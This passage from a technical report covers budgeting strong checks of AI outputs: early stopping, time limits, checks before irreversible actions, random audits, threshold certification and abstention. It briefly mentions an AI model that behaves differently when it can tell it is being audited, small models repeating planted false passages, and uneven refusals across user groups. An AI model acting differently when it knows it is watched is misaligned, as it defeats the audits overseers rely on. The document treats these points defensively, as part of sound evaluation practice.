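| Arguments per claim | 15.0 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Seconds per claim | 28.4 | 16.5 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| Estimated electricity cost, all claims | €1.23 | €0.72 | €0.09 | €0.05 |
| Accuracy | 55.7% | 53.3% | 42.0% | 42.5% |

Running time fell by 42.0% on QuanTemp and 43.7% on ClaimDecomp. Estimated cost fell by the same percentages because Prakash calculated it from the running time, at a fixed power draw and electricity price.

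On QuanTemp, the drop in accuracy means about 61 more wrong verdicts, while the savings are 52 cents' worth of electricity and about 12 seconds per claim. Each version generated its own arguments, so part of the drop could be chance, but another run showed a similar drop of 1.7 points. The small gain on ClaimDecomp is one more correct verdict.

Early stopping also did not speed up the slowest cases. On QuanTemp, 52% of claims needed no more than five usable arguments, but 44.5% reached the limit of 15. The average was 9.2, although only 67 claims used between six and ten. A service with a strict time limit might prefer to run all 15 attempts at once. Each attempt took about two seconds to write and score, so with enough processors most claims could finish in a few seconds, but every claim would use the computation of all 15 attempts.

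Prakash also tried to save time by scoring fewer arguments. A simple formula predicted which ones were worth scoring, using features such as whether the numbers in an argument appeared in the evidence. On QuanTemp this cut the number of scoring calls by a further 9.4%, but the total running time rose from 11.4 to 12.4 hours. The system had to write several arguments to choose from before it scored any, and this added more time than the reduced scoring saved.

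Early stopping can save time even when the checker is inaccurate. When Prakash replaced the scoring model with a general 7B reasoning model, early stopping cut the time per claim by 68%, from 22.6 to 7.2 seconds. But accuracy was only about 47% with or without early stopping, well below the original scorer's.

Checking the scores repeatedly also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass, as retrying does. Successive scores usually overlap, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One remedy is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and, for wrong outputs, never grows on average. The chance that a wrong output's measure ever reaches 1 ÷ *α* is then at most *α*, however often the system checks. To limit false accepts to 5%, the system releases an output only when the measure reaches 20. Building such a measure requires scores from outputs known to be wrong.

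*Compute When Worth It* likewise sets stopping thresholds to limit the error rate while using as little computing as possible. An upper threshold stops the reasoning when the model is confident, though its answer may be wrong. A lower threshold can also stop the reasoning.

*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) extends the idea to a whole task. Its system, AVA, divides the user's budget among searching, sampling more answers and checking, based on its uncertainty and the estimated gain from each. It runs its checks in a cascade that can stop early. In tests with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics, programming and questions that require several facts, AVA was as reliable as fixed methods at lower cost.

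AVA's budget doesn't guarantee an answer by a deadline. The example in llmsresearch's *Anytime Verified Agents (AVA)* (2026), the project's code page, sets limits of 800 tokens, 20 tool calls and 20 checks, but no time limit. A single slow database could keep a customer waiting too long while the system stayed within all three limits, so a service that uses such a system needs a separate time limit.

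### Dividing a time limit

A developer can divide a time limit as follows:

1. Set the limit as a percentile, such as 95% of answers within 45 seconds.
2. Measure how long each stage takes in its slowest 5% of cases, including queues and retries. Then time the whole process, because the stages are rarely all slow at once.
3. Set aside a reserve for recording the result, switching to a fallback and sending the reply.
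4. Give generation its own cutoff, so that a long answer can't use up the time for checking. Allow enough time for the model to finish most answers.
5. Run independent checks in parallel. Start the strong check only if enough time remains for it to finish.
6. Decide in advance what happens after a timeout, and record every one.

In the running example, suppose the time limit is 45 seconds. Generation may take 10 seconds, the cheap check takes 1 and the reserve is 4, which leaves 30 seconds for the strong check. That check normally takes 60 seconds, but Anthropic's fast mode could shorten the check to about 24 at double the price. The two thresholds become 0.40 and 0.92, so the middle group still goes to the strong check. The total daily cost rises from $95 to $151, but withholding the middle group would raise it to $244.

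### Actions that cannot be undone

Microsoft Research's *Introducing Interwhen* argues that agents' intermediate actions need checking as well as their final output, and gives sending an email and writing to an organisation's database as examples of changes that may be irreversible. Correcting an output later doesn't reverse a payment it has already triggered, so the deadline for a check should depend on what the output will do.

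| Output | When the check must finish | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the user can safely read before a correction | Before or soon after display | Release it if the score is high enough, and keep checking |
| Text that the user may act on at once, such as a drug dose | Before display | Hold it |
| An action that the service can reverse, such as moving a file to a recycle bin | Before the chance to reverse it ends | Reverse it |
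| An action that nobody can reverse, such as a payment | Before the action | Don't act |

Developers can sometimes move an action to a safer row. An email system can hold each message for five minutes before sending it, which is enough time for the strong check. An agent can write changes to a copy of a database and apply them after the check. The check should cover the exact recipient, amount or file, and the software should rerun it if any of these changes before the action.

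Doing nothing can also cause permanent harm, for example if an agent misses a filing deadline while waiting for the result of a check. In such cases the agent should prepare the action early enough for the check to finish, and a person should be available to decide if it doesn't finish in time.

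## Estimating the errors among outputs that were not checked

In the running example, the service releases 700 answers a day on the cheap check's score alone and runs the strong check only on the 280 with middle scores. The strong check finds 75 of those 280 wrong, an error rate of 27%. The rate is 1% among the 700 released answers and 10% among all 1,000. If the service took 27% as its overall rate, it would expect 270 wrong answers a day when there are actually 100.

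The checked answers give a misleading error rate because the service picked doubtful ones to check. Another year of the same checks wouldn't correct it, because they would never include a high-scoring answer.

### Verification bias

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates the range of possible error rates when only some outputs have been checked. The lowest rate counts every unchecked output as right, and the highest counts every one as wrong. On one day of the running example, 205 answers pass the strong check, 75 fail it and 720 don't get it, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 79.5%. For the 700 released answers, the range is 0% to 100%.

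The cheap check's scores suggest a 1% error rate among the released answers, but only if the scores are still calibrated. Confirming that requires strong checks on high-scoring answers. Estimates from uncalibrated scores can be far off. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) estimated the error rate among patients whose treatment records had not yet been reviewed. With calibrated scores, the estimate fell to 5% once reviewers had covered 56% of the patients, while the true rate had reached 5% at 42%. With the model's own stated confidence, the estimate did not fall to 5% until reviewers had covered 84%, which was 21 percentage points later than the true rate did in that case. Reviewers who waited for that estimate would have spent time on many records that were already correct.

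Estimating from a selected group in this way causes verification bias. The term comes from medical testing, where Begg and Greenes analysed the problem in 1983. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal screening result, so they rarely learn which patients with normal results are ill. Cronin and Vickers give an example with 500 invented patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008).

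| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated cases in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cases represent about 50 among all patients with a normal scan. Begg and Greenes's correction applies the biopsy results to all patients with the same scan result, which lowers the scan's estimated catch rate to 57%. A cheap check of AI outputs can seem to catch a larger share of errors than it does for the same reason, if most of the strong checks are done on outputs it flagged.

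The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the rates within each result group become biased if doctors also used other information about the patient. The same would happen if the service's staff picked the middle-group answers that looked odd to check.

### Auditing a random sample

The remedy is an audit sample, in which every output has a known chance of getting a strong check:

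1. Group the outputs by score, and by anything else likely to affect the error rate, such as the subject.
2. Set a chance of selection above zero for each group, and record it with each output.
3. Once an answer is final, have the software draw at random whether to audit it.
4. Run the strong check on the selected answers, with the full evidence.
5. Divide each error found by its chance of selection. An error from a group with a 5% chance counts as 20 errors.
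6. Add up the weighted errors, divide by the total number of outputs, and calculate an interval.

Statisticians call step 5 inverse-probability weighting. The table applies it to 20 days of the running example, with results that match the true rates exactly.

| Group | Answers | Chance of selection | Strong checks | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 14,000 | 5% | 700 | 7 | 20 | 140 |
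| Middle score | 5,600 | 100% | 5,600 | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Low score | 400 | 25% | 100 | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 6,400 | 1,597 | | 2,000 |

The estimate is 2,000 errors in 20,000 answers, or 10%, with a 95% interval of about 9.5% to 10.5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 25%. For the high group alone, the interval is about 0.4% to 2.1%, so the service released between about 55 and 290 wrong answers.

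Auditing 5% of the high group costs $7 a day, and auditing 25% of the low group costs $1. Batch processing can halve these costs if the audit runs after release. A service that uses Selective Strong Verification already makes random strong checks, so it only has to record their probabilities.

The audit also shows how much a better choice of outputs to check would help. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relation

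error rate among unchecked outputs = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) ÷ (1 − share of outputs checked).

If the service ran the strong check on every answer in the middle and low groups, it would check 30% of answers and catch 93% of errors. The error rate among the remaining 70% of answers would be 10% × 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 1%.

Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model, and a small minimum keeps every post eligible. Because the estimate divides by that chance, a poor risk score widens its interval but doesn't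 bias it.

Very unequal weights waste audits, though. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 audited items each have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4.

### How many audits rare errors need

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule to surgeons who have had no complications so far. After *n* cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about

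3 ÷ *n*, for *n* above 30.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no errors in *n* audits, which is (1 − *e*)^*n* when the error rate is *e*. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so if 300 audits find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. Some statisticians use a stricter 2.5% chance, which raises the limit to about 1.2% (see *single event*, a note on a University of York site).

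| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed, all without an error | Cost | Time at 35 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $60 | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $600 | 86 days |
| 0.04% | 7,500 | $1,500 | 7 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $6,000 | over 2 years |

If a wrong answer about a drug dose cost $500, as in the earlier example, the service could accept an error rate of at most 0.04% without a strong check. Very few services could confirm a rate that low by auditing, so checking every dose answer is more practical.

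The true error rate also has to be well below the limit for the audits to be likely to find no errors. If 1% of the high group is wrong, 300 audits will find no errors only about 5% of the time. A more typical result is three errors, which gives an interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. Estimating a rate to within half its value in either direction requires finding about 15 errors, which takes about 1,500 audits if the error rate is 1%.

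Small counts also make the weighted estimates unstable. On about 70% of days, 35 audits of the high group find no errors, which gives an estimate of zero wrong releases. On about a quarter of days they find one, which gives an estimate of 20. The true number is 7. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants reported a corrected catch rate of 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculated that finding a single missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%. The service should therefore combine several weeks of audits before it draws conclusions about the high group.

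### Dividing the audits among groups

When the number of audits is fixed, dividing them equally among groups is usually wasteful. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 answers audited, equal division gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy, while division in proportion to group size gave 2.46 points. The best possible division gave 2.41 points but requires knowing how much correctness varies within each group, so proportional division is a good default.

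It does less well when errors are concentrated in a small group or do more harm there. To estimate the total loss from errors as precisely as possible, the number of audits in a group should be proportional to

number of outputs × loss per error × √(*e*(1 − *e*)),

where *e* is the group's expected error rate. An earlier section supposed that 50 of the 700 high-scoring answers were about tax and that 6 of the 7 errors were among them. Of 35 daily audits, proportional division would give the tax answers two or three. The formula gives them 14, or 27 if a wrong tax answer costs five times as much as any other.

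A developer doesn't know *e* before the audit, because the audit is meant to estimate it. The developer can start with a proportional pilot and then adjust, but should still audit a minimum number of outputs in every group. Otherwise, a group with an expected error rate of zero would get no audits, and that estimate would never be corrected.

Auditing mostly flagged outputs would leave errors among the unflagged ones unmeasured, and these errors can matter most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) deals with research that uses AI-written labels. In its application, all of the bias came from items the AI had failed to flag.

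### Combining cheap scores with trusted labels

The cheap check has already scored every answer, and those scores can make the audit more precise even if they are biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the cheap predictions and correct it using a small labelled sample:

estimated error rate = average predicted rate + average of (actual − predicted) in the labelled sample.

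"Actual" is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. With *n* labelled outputs and *N* others that have only predictions, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (actual − predicted) ÷ *n* + variance of predicted ÷ *N*).

Suppose the scores in the running example now predict too few errors, with rates of 1%, 15% and 55% in the three groups instead of 1%, 27% and 90%. The average predicted rate over 10,000 answers is 6%. The service also draws 400 answers at random from all three groups and runs the strong check on each. The scores predict 24 errors in this sample, but the strong check finds 40. The difference is 4% of the sample, so the service adds 4 percentage points to the predicted rate and estimates an error rate of 10%. The interval is plus or minus 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 using the 400 strong-check labels alone. Reaching the same precision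 with labels alone would take about 520 labels.

The saving is modest because the scores do not indicate which of the middle-group answers are wrong. There would be almost no saving within the high group because its scores are nearly identical, so the numbers of audits in the previous table still apply. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that uninformative predictions do not change the number of labels required.

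Bad predictions can even widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much weight the predictions get, but that weight is hard to estimate from few labels.

An auditor can also measure a cheap judge's error rates on human-labelled outputs, run the judge on many other outputs, and correct the result for those errors. Choi and colleagues compared this method with a plain random audit for 56 pairs of models, with one model in each pair answering questions and the other judging the answers. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 pairs on text questions and for none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as auditing without it. GPT-5.5 gets about 80% of those questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would score nearly as well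 as Sonnet did. To reduce the number of labels needed, a judge has to accept right answers much more often than wrong ones.

All these intervals assume that the developer fixed the sample size in advance. If the developer instead looks at the results every day and stops when they seem good enough, the 95% intervals will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid with such stopping. The probability of auditing an output can depend on all earlier results, but not on the label that the audit would reveal.

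### Certifying a threshold while the service runs

A service may need to show at any moment that its released outputs meet an error limit. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a method (CSA) that tests a set of possible release thresholds, usually 15, as verdicts arrive. For each threshold, CSA keeps a running measure of evidence like the one described for early stopping. The measure starts at 1, and each output that would pass the threshold multiplies it by

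1 − *s*(*b* − *α*).

Here *b* is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right, *α* is the error limit, and *s* sets how much each verdict changes the measure. With a limit of 5% and an *s* of 0.5, a right output multiplies the measure by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. If more than 5% of the outputs that pass are wrong, the measure shrinks on average, so a high value is evidence that the threshold is safe. With 15 thresholds, CSA certifies a threshold when the measure for that threshold reaches 300, which keeps the chance of ever certifying an unsafe one at or below 5%. The service then uses the most permissive certified threshold.

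Reaching 300 takes 231 correct outputs in a row, and each wrong one cancels the progress from about 26 correct ones. By the rule for zero errors, a single audit of one threshold could rule out a 5% error rate with 60 checks that find no errors. The extra checks are needed because the process tests 15 thresholds and looks at the results continually.

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the error rate among released outputs stays below the limit plus a margin at all times, and that this margin shrinks as the service releases more outputs. They assume that stricter thresholds have lower error rates and that safe thresholds stay safe, or become less safe only by a known amount.

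The basic version runs the strong check on every output, including those the service withholds. Three variants relax this.

| Checking | Does the guarantee hold? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed, with verdicts arriving in batches | Yes, if the scores are updated using only outputs with verdicts | Certification waits for the verdicts |
| Partial, on released outputs only | Yes | More permissive thresholds get no evidence, so the service can't move to one |
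| Random, with probability *π* | Yes, if the draw doesn't depend on whether the output is right | The expected wait can be up to 1 ÷ *π* times as long |

When checking is random, CSA divides each result by *π*, as in an ordinary audit. Khosravi and Huo tested this on mathematics problems in 20 runs of 2,000 answers, with an error limit of 40%.

| Chance of a check | Checks per run | Answers before the first certificate | Share released | Error rate among released | Runs with a violation |
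|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 405 | 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 199 | 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

The first certificate took about 60 to 70 checks at every rate, so random checking saves checks only after that point. Before then, it spreads the checks over more answers, and the service withholds answers it could have released. Withholding them explains both the smaller share released and the lower error rate.

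The average error rate was always well below 40%, but the number of runs that exceeded the limit at some point rose from one to six. The theorem allows temporary excesses within its margin, and 20 runs are too few for a precise comparison. Still, a service that has promised never to exceed a limit shouldn't assume that sampled checks protect it as well as full checks early on.

### When an audit misleads

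An audit's results apply to the period it covers. If the high group's error rate rises from 1% to 5% in the last week of a four-week audit, the combined figure is 2%, which hides most of the change. When the model version or the questions change, the service should start a new audit and report its dates.

CSA can discard its certificates at regular intervals and start again. Recertifying takes about 100 to 400 outputs, and Khosravi and Huo suggest doing it every 1,000 to 2,000 outputs when conditions change moderately. But if the service checks only 5% of outputs, certification could take up to 20 times as many outputs, or 2,000 to 8,000. The certificates might then expire before the service could use them, so a service that expects frequent changes needs to check a larger share of its outputs.

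The strong check can also be wrong. If it catches a share *c* of wrong outputs and fails a share *f* of right ones, an audit of a group with true error rate *w* will measure

*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*.

As with alarms, *f* matters most when errors are rare. In the high group of the running example, a strong check with a *c* of 90% and an *f* of 1% would report 1.89% errors instead of 1%. The service can correct this with

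*w* = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*),

but the result is sensitive to *f*. If the service wrongly believed that *f* was 1.5%, it would arrive at 0.44%. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest therefore treats sudden increases as suspect, labels the same posts again and sends the most influential ones to experts.

Having several models confirm each audit result may not fix the problem. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 26% of invalid labels got past all 14 language models validating them. A service needs people, or a different kind of test, to review part of the audit, including outputs that the strong check passed.

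Clustered errors make an audit less informative when it samples whole clusters. Suppose an audit covers 30 answers with ten claims each and finds no errors. If the 300 claims were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1%. But claims in the same answer often depend on the same source. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the 300 claims provide about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 81, independent claims, and the limit rises to about 3.7%. Auditing one claim from each of 300 answers avoids this. Clusters in time are harder to handle. If a source goes out of date a few times a year and makes 200 answers wrong in one day, two months of clean audits may not include such a day.

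An audit fails if the producer of the outputs can predict which ones will be audited. A supplier that knows the service audits every twentieth report can take more care with those. An AI model might also behave differently if audited requests contain a special instruction. The service should process all requests the same way until the outputs are final, then randomly select which ones to audit and keep the selection hidden from the producer.

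Missing verdicts can bias an audit even when nobody is trying to evade it. If the strong check times out on 10 of 300 sampled answers and the other 290 are right, the error rate in the sample could be from 0% to 3.3%. Replacing those 10 with easier answers would hide this uncertainty, so the service should finish the checks later or have a person check those answers.

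## Choosing whether to release, soften, escalate or withhold an answer

An audit estimates how many errors a service lets through overall, but the service must still handle each doubtful answer. When it can't run the strong check because the budget has run out or the check is down, it can release the answer, make it less specific, pass it to a person or withhold it.

### The price of a missing check

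Chow set out the classic rule for when to withhold an answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. A system should do this (Chow's word is "reject") when the expected loss from giving the answer exceeds the loss from giving none.

In the running example, releasing an answer costs less than withholding it when *w*, the probability that the answer is right, is above 5/6 (about 0.83), the break-even point found earlier. Without a strong check, this is the only threshold. In Chow's original version, withholding costs the same whether or not the answer is right. If every withheld answer cost the service $1, perhaps because each customer phoned instead, releasing would cost less when 5(1 − *w*) < 1, so the threshold would fall to 0.80.

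The missing check matters most for the 280 answers with middle scores (205 right and 75 wrong). Withholding them all loses $205 a day and releasing them all loses $375, so withholding is better, but it costs $149 a day more than checking. The service can recover some of this by using each answer's own score instead of the group's average. Suppose 100 of the answers score 0.90 and the other 180 about 0.64. Releasing the 100 loses $50 and withholding the rest loses $115, or $165 in total. This only works if the scores are calibrated. If they were all too high, the service could release all 280 answers and lose $375.

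### Coverage and risk

Two measures describe how a rule for releasing or withholding answers performs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define coverage as the share of cases in which the system gives an answer, and selective risk as the average loss on those answers. If every error counts the same, selective risk is the error rate among released answers.

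| What the service releases | Coverage | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| High group | 70% | 1% |
| High and middle groups | 98% | 8.4% |
| Everything | 100% | 10% |
| High group, plus middle answers that pass the strong check | 90.5% | 0.8% |

The first three rows are points on a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate as the service lowers its threshold and releases more answers. A better score gives a lower curve. The last row lies far below this curve because the strong check adds information that the score lacks.

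A developer can choose a point on the curve by assigning a cost to withholding an answer, capping the error rate, or setting a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which releases answers below some level of risk, withholds those above it, and, if necessary, chooses at random among those exactly at that level. With a cap of 5%, for example, the service could release the high group and 128 randomly chosen answers from the middle group, but releasing those 128 would lose about $78 more than withholding them. A developer who picks a round number such as 5% without comparing the losses can therefore lose more money than necessary.

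Limiting how often the system withholds an answer makes sense when someone has to process the withheld cases. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends such a limit when processing speed is the bottleneck and nobody can set a precise penalty for abstaining.

### Giving a less specific answer

A long answer may be wrong in only one detail. Withholding the whole answer loses the correct parts, and even deleting only the doubtful sentence may remove something useful. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes Selective Abstraction, which replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones.

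The model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim rated below a threshold, it writes less specific versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. For example, "born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" or "born in 1897". The model then rewrites the remaining claims as continuous text.

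To measure how much information survives, the researchers count how many people or things each claim could describe. If a claim fits *m* of *M* people, its information is

1 − log *m* ÷ log *M*.

The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains, and risk is the share of claims that Wikipedia does not support.

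The researchers tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas. They summarised each risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on the biographies. Prompting a model to soften or remove its own uncertain claims in one pass was less effective. With the same amount of information kept, the share of unsupported claims was 11 percentage points higher on the biographies and 4 points higher on the other questions.

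The method relies on the model's stated confidence, so it does not correct errors the model states with confidence. It also adds several model calls. Goren and colleagues warn against treating a vaguer claim as independently verified.

In the running example, suppose the service softens all 280 middle answers, and that losing detail costs 30 cents for each of the 205 that were already right. If 95% of the softened answers are right, the total loss is about $132, compared with $205 from withholding. If only 90% are right, the loss is about $202, so softening is barely better than withholding. Some questions have no useful vaguer answer. A customer who wants to return a coat bought in a sale needs a yes or a no, and "the shop generally accepts returns" would still mislead.

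### Stopping before the answer is finished

A system can also stop a model partway through an answer, which saves the remaining tokens. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Davidov, Cohen and colleagues train a small network to estimate, from the model's internal state after each token, the chance that the final answer will be right. Generation stops when this chance falls below the value of the fallback. For example, if a right answer is worth 1 and passing the question to a stronger model is worth 0.6, generation stops when the chance falls below 0.6.

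The researchers compared this with methods that decide once, either before the model starts or after a fixed number of tokens. The table shows results on olympiad mathematics when the system abandoned 90% of the problems.

| Model | Right answers with no abstention | Right among answers given: best single decision | Right among answers given: decision at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
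| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

High accuracy among the remaining answers can hide the loss of many correct ones. On 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would get about 160 right without abstaining. With 90% abstention, it gives 100 answers, 64 of them right, and loses about 96 that would have been right. At the running example's prices, the 36 errors and 96 lost answers cost $276, whereas withholding everything would cost $160. Qwen's 91% accuracy is above the 83% threshold, so its answers are worth releasing.

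Deciding at every token whether to abstain saved somewhat less computing than deciding before the model started writing, because the model had written part of the answer before abstaining. It saved 92% to 95% as many tokens at 90% abstention, and 63% to 86% as many at 10% abstention. Training the network requires access to the model's internal state and a set of answers with known results, so a service that uses a closed model through its provider usually can't train it.

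### Telling a model to abstain

Adding an instruction such as "abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information" takes much less work. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested such instructions on three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions using five retrieved passages. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, for example by changing a song's singer from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

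When the evidence was missing, the instruction worked, and no model answered more than 1% of the questions. When the passage was misleading, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or fact. These passages contained enough information for an answer, but it was false.

Two further checks called the model a second time without any passages, to get its answer from training alone. One abstained if this answer differed from the first. The other used a separate model to test whether any passage contradicted the answer from training.

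| Procedure | Questions answered with a misleading passage | Questions answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the two answers differ | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the remembered answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

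The extra checks stopped most of the misleading answers but also many good ones, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how common misleading passages are. If we use the running example's losses and pessimistically assume that every answer lost on good passages was right, comparing the two answers is worthwhile once about 25% of questions come with a misleading passage, and the passage test is worthwhile at about 15%. Both figures leave out the price of the extra calls.

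Setiawan did not test large models, which retain more information and might detect more false passages. But earlier work cited in the study found that leading models also followed false passages if they were coherent and convincing.

### Rules that force an abstention

A developer can also enforce abstention with code. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, examined a fact-checker in which a 9B model gave a verdict and rules then replaced any poorly supported verdict with "not enough information". The rules replaced the verdicts on 24 of 293 claims.

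| Rule | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The judge must have marked at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict | 3 | 6 |
| A claim about what someone said needs a second review | 7 | 3 |
| A verdict of conflicting evidence needs passages on both sides | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 14 |

"Not enough information" was the correct label for only five of the 14 wrong verdicts. The rules therefore removed ten correct verdicts and added five, so the total correct fell from 220 to 215. On AVeriTeC, a set of 100 real-world claims, it fell from 71 to 65.

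Accuracy scores penalize an unnecessary abstention and a false verdict equally, but most services don't consider them equally bad. At the running example's prices, the rules lose $10 and save $70. Even the second-review rule, the worst of the three, loses $7 and saves $15. This calculation assumes readers understand "not enough information" as a refusal to decide. If they take it as a finding about the evidence, it can also mislead them.

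Some of the lost verdicts were easy to avoid. Words such as "declared" triggered the second-review rule, and the second review then rejected a correct verdict about when a county had declared its first coronavirus case. The rule also treated "states" as a verb in a claim about revenue going to states. In five other cases, the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false but gave the verdict "supported". The rules correctly stopped these verdicts, but they could only abstain. Taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right label in all five cases.

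When a model abstains, the service can therefore make a cheap second attempt before giving up. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 label each option in 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions as true, false or unknown. If it labelled any option unknown, the software looked up that option's terms in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and the model judged all the options again. The share of questions it got right rose from 82.9% to 92.5%.

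Such a trigger catches an error only if the model flags its answer as uncertain. When GPT-5.5 judged the options without first writing out its reasoning, it abstained on about 2% and got about 10% of the rest wrong.

### What people do after a refusal

A withheld answer can't mislead anyone, and withholding doubtful answers makes the released ones more reliable. But a service that withheld every answer would be useless, even though it made no errors. A customer who doesn't get an answer may also take the question to a worse source.

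Suppose a customer who gets no answer always asks somewhere else, and that source is wrong with probability *u*. The expected harm to the customer is $5 × *u* if the service withholds its answer and $5 × (1 − *w*) if the service releases it. Middle-group answers are wrong 27% of the time, so if the other source is wrong 40% of the time, withholding leaves the customer worse off. A company may choose not to count other sources' errors, but a public health service would probably want to. The abstention studies above measure only the system's own answers, so their results leave out the harm from those errors.

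Davidov and colleagues warn that users may assume a model always abstains when it is uncertain, and so trust whatever answers it releases. They add that the model may refuse some groups of users more often than others. A service can test for this by comparing refusal rates across groups and including withheld answers in its audits.

### How many answers people can review

Passing the doubtful answers to people avoids both errors and refusals, but at 10 minutes each, 280 reviews a day would take about 47 hours. One reviewer working eight hours without a break completes 48, so the service would need six. At $5 a review, their work would cost $1,400 a day, far more than the $205 lost by withholding. Human review is worth its cost only when wrong releases and lost right answers are both expensive. If a wrong release cost $100 and a lost right answer cost $20, for example, a typical middle answer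 would cost about $27 to release and $14.60 to withhold, so a $5 review would be worth buying.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general condition. If *V* outputs need review, each takes *L* minutes, and reviewers have *C* minutes in total, thorough review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

With one reviewer, the service has 480 minutes for 2,800 minutes of work, or 17% of what it needs. It must review fewer answers or review each one less thoroughly.

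Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of errors, but a reviewer who rushes through all 280 answers, spending under two minutes on each, catches only 40%. The rushed reviewer lets through 45 wrong answers, which lose $225. If a careful reviewer checks 48 answers and the service withholds the other 232, about one error gets through and the total loss is about $176, nearly all of it from withheld right answers. The rushed reviewer still finds more errors (30, compared with about 12), so a manager who counted only the errors found would prefer the arrangement that loses more money.

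Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 answers a day and 10 minutes per review, the first system would need two more full-time reviewers than the second.

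When time is short, the riskiest answers aren't always the best ones to review. According to *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would cause, and how long the review takes. A simple version ranks answers by

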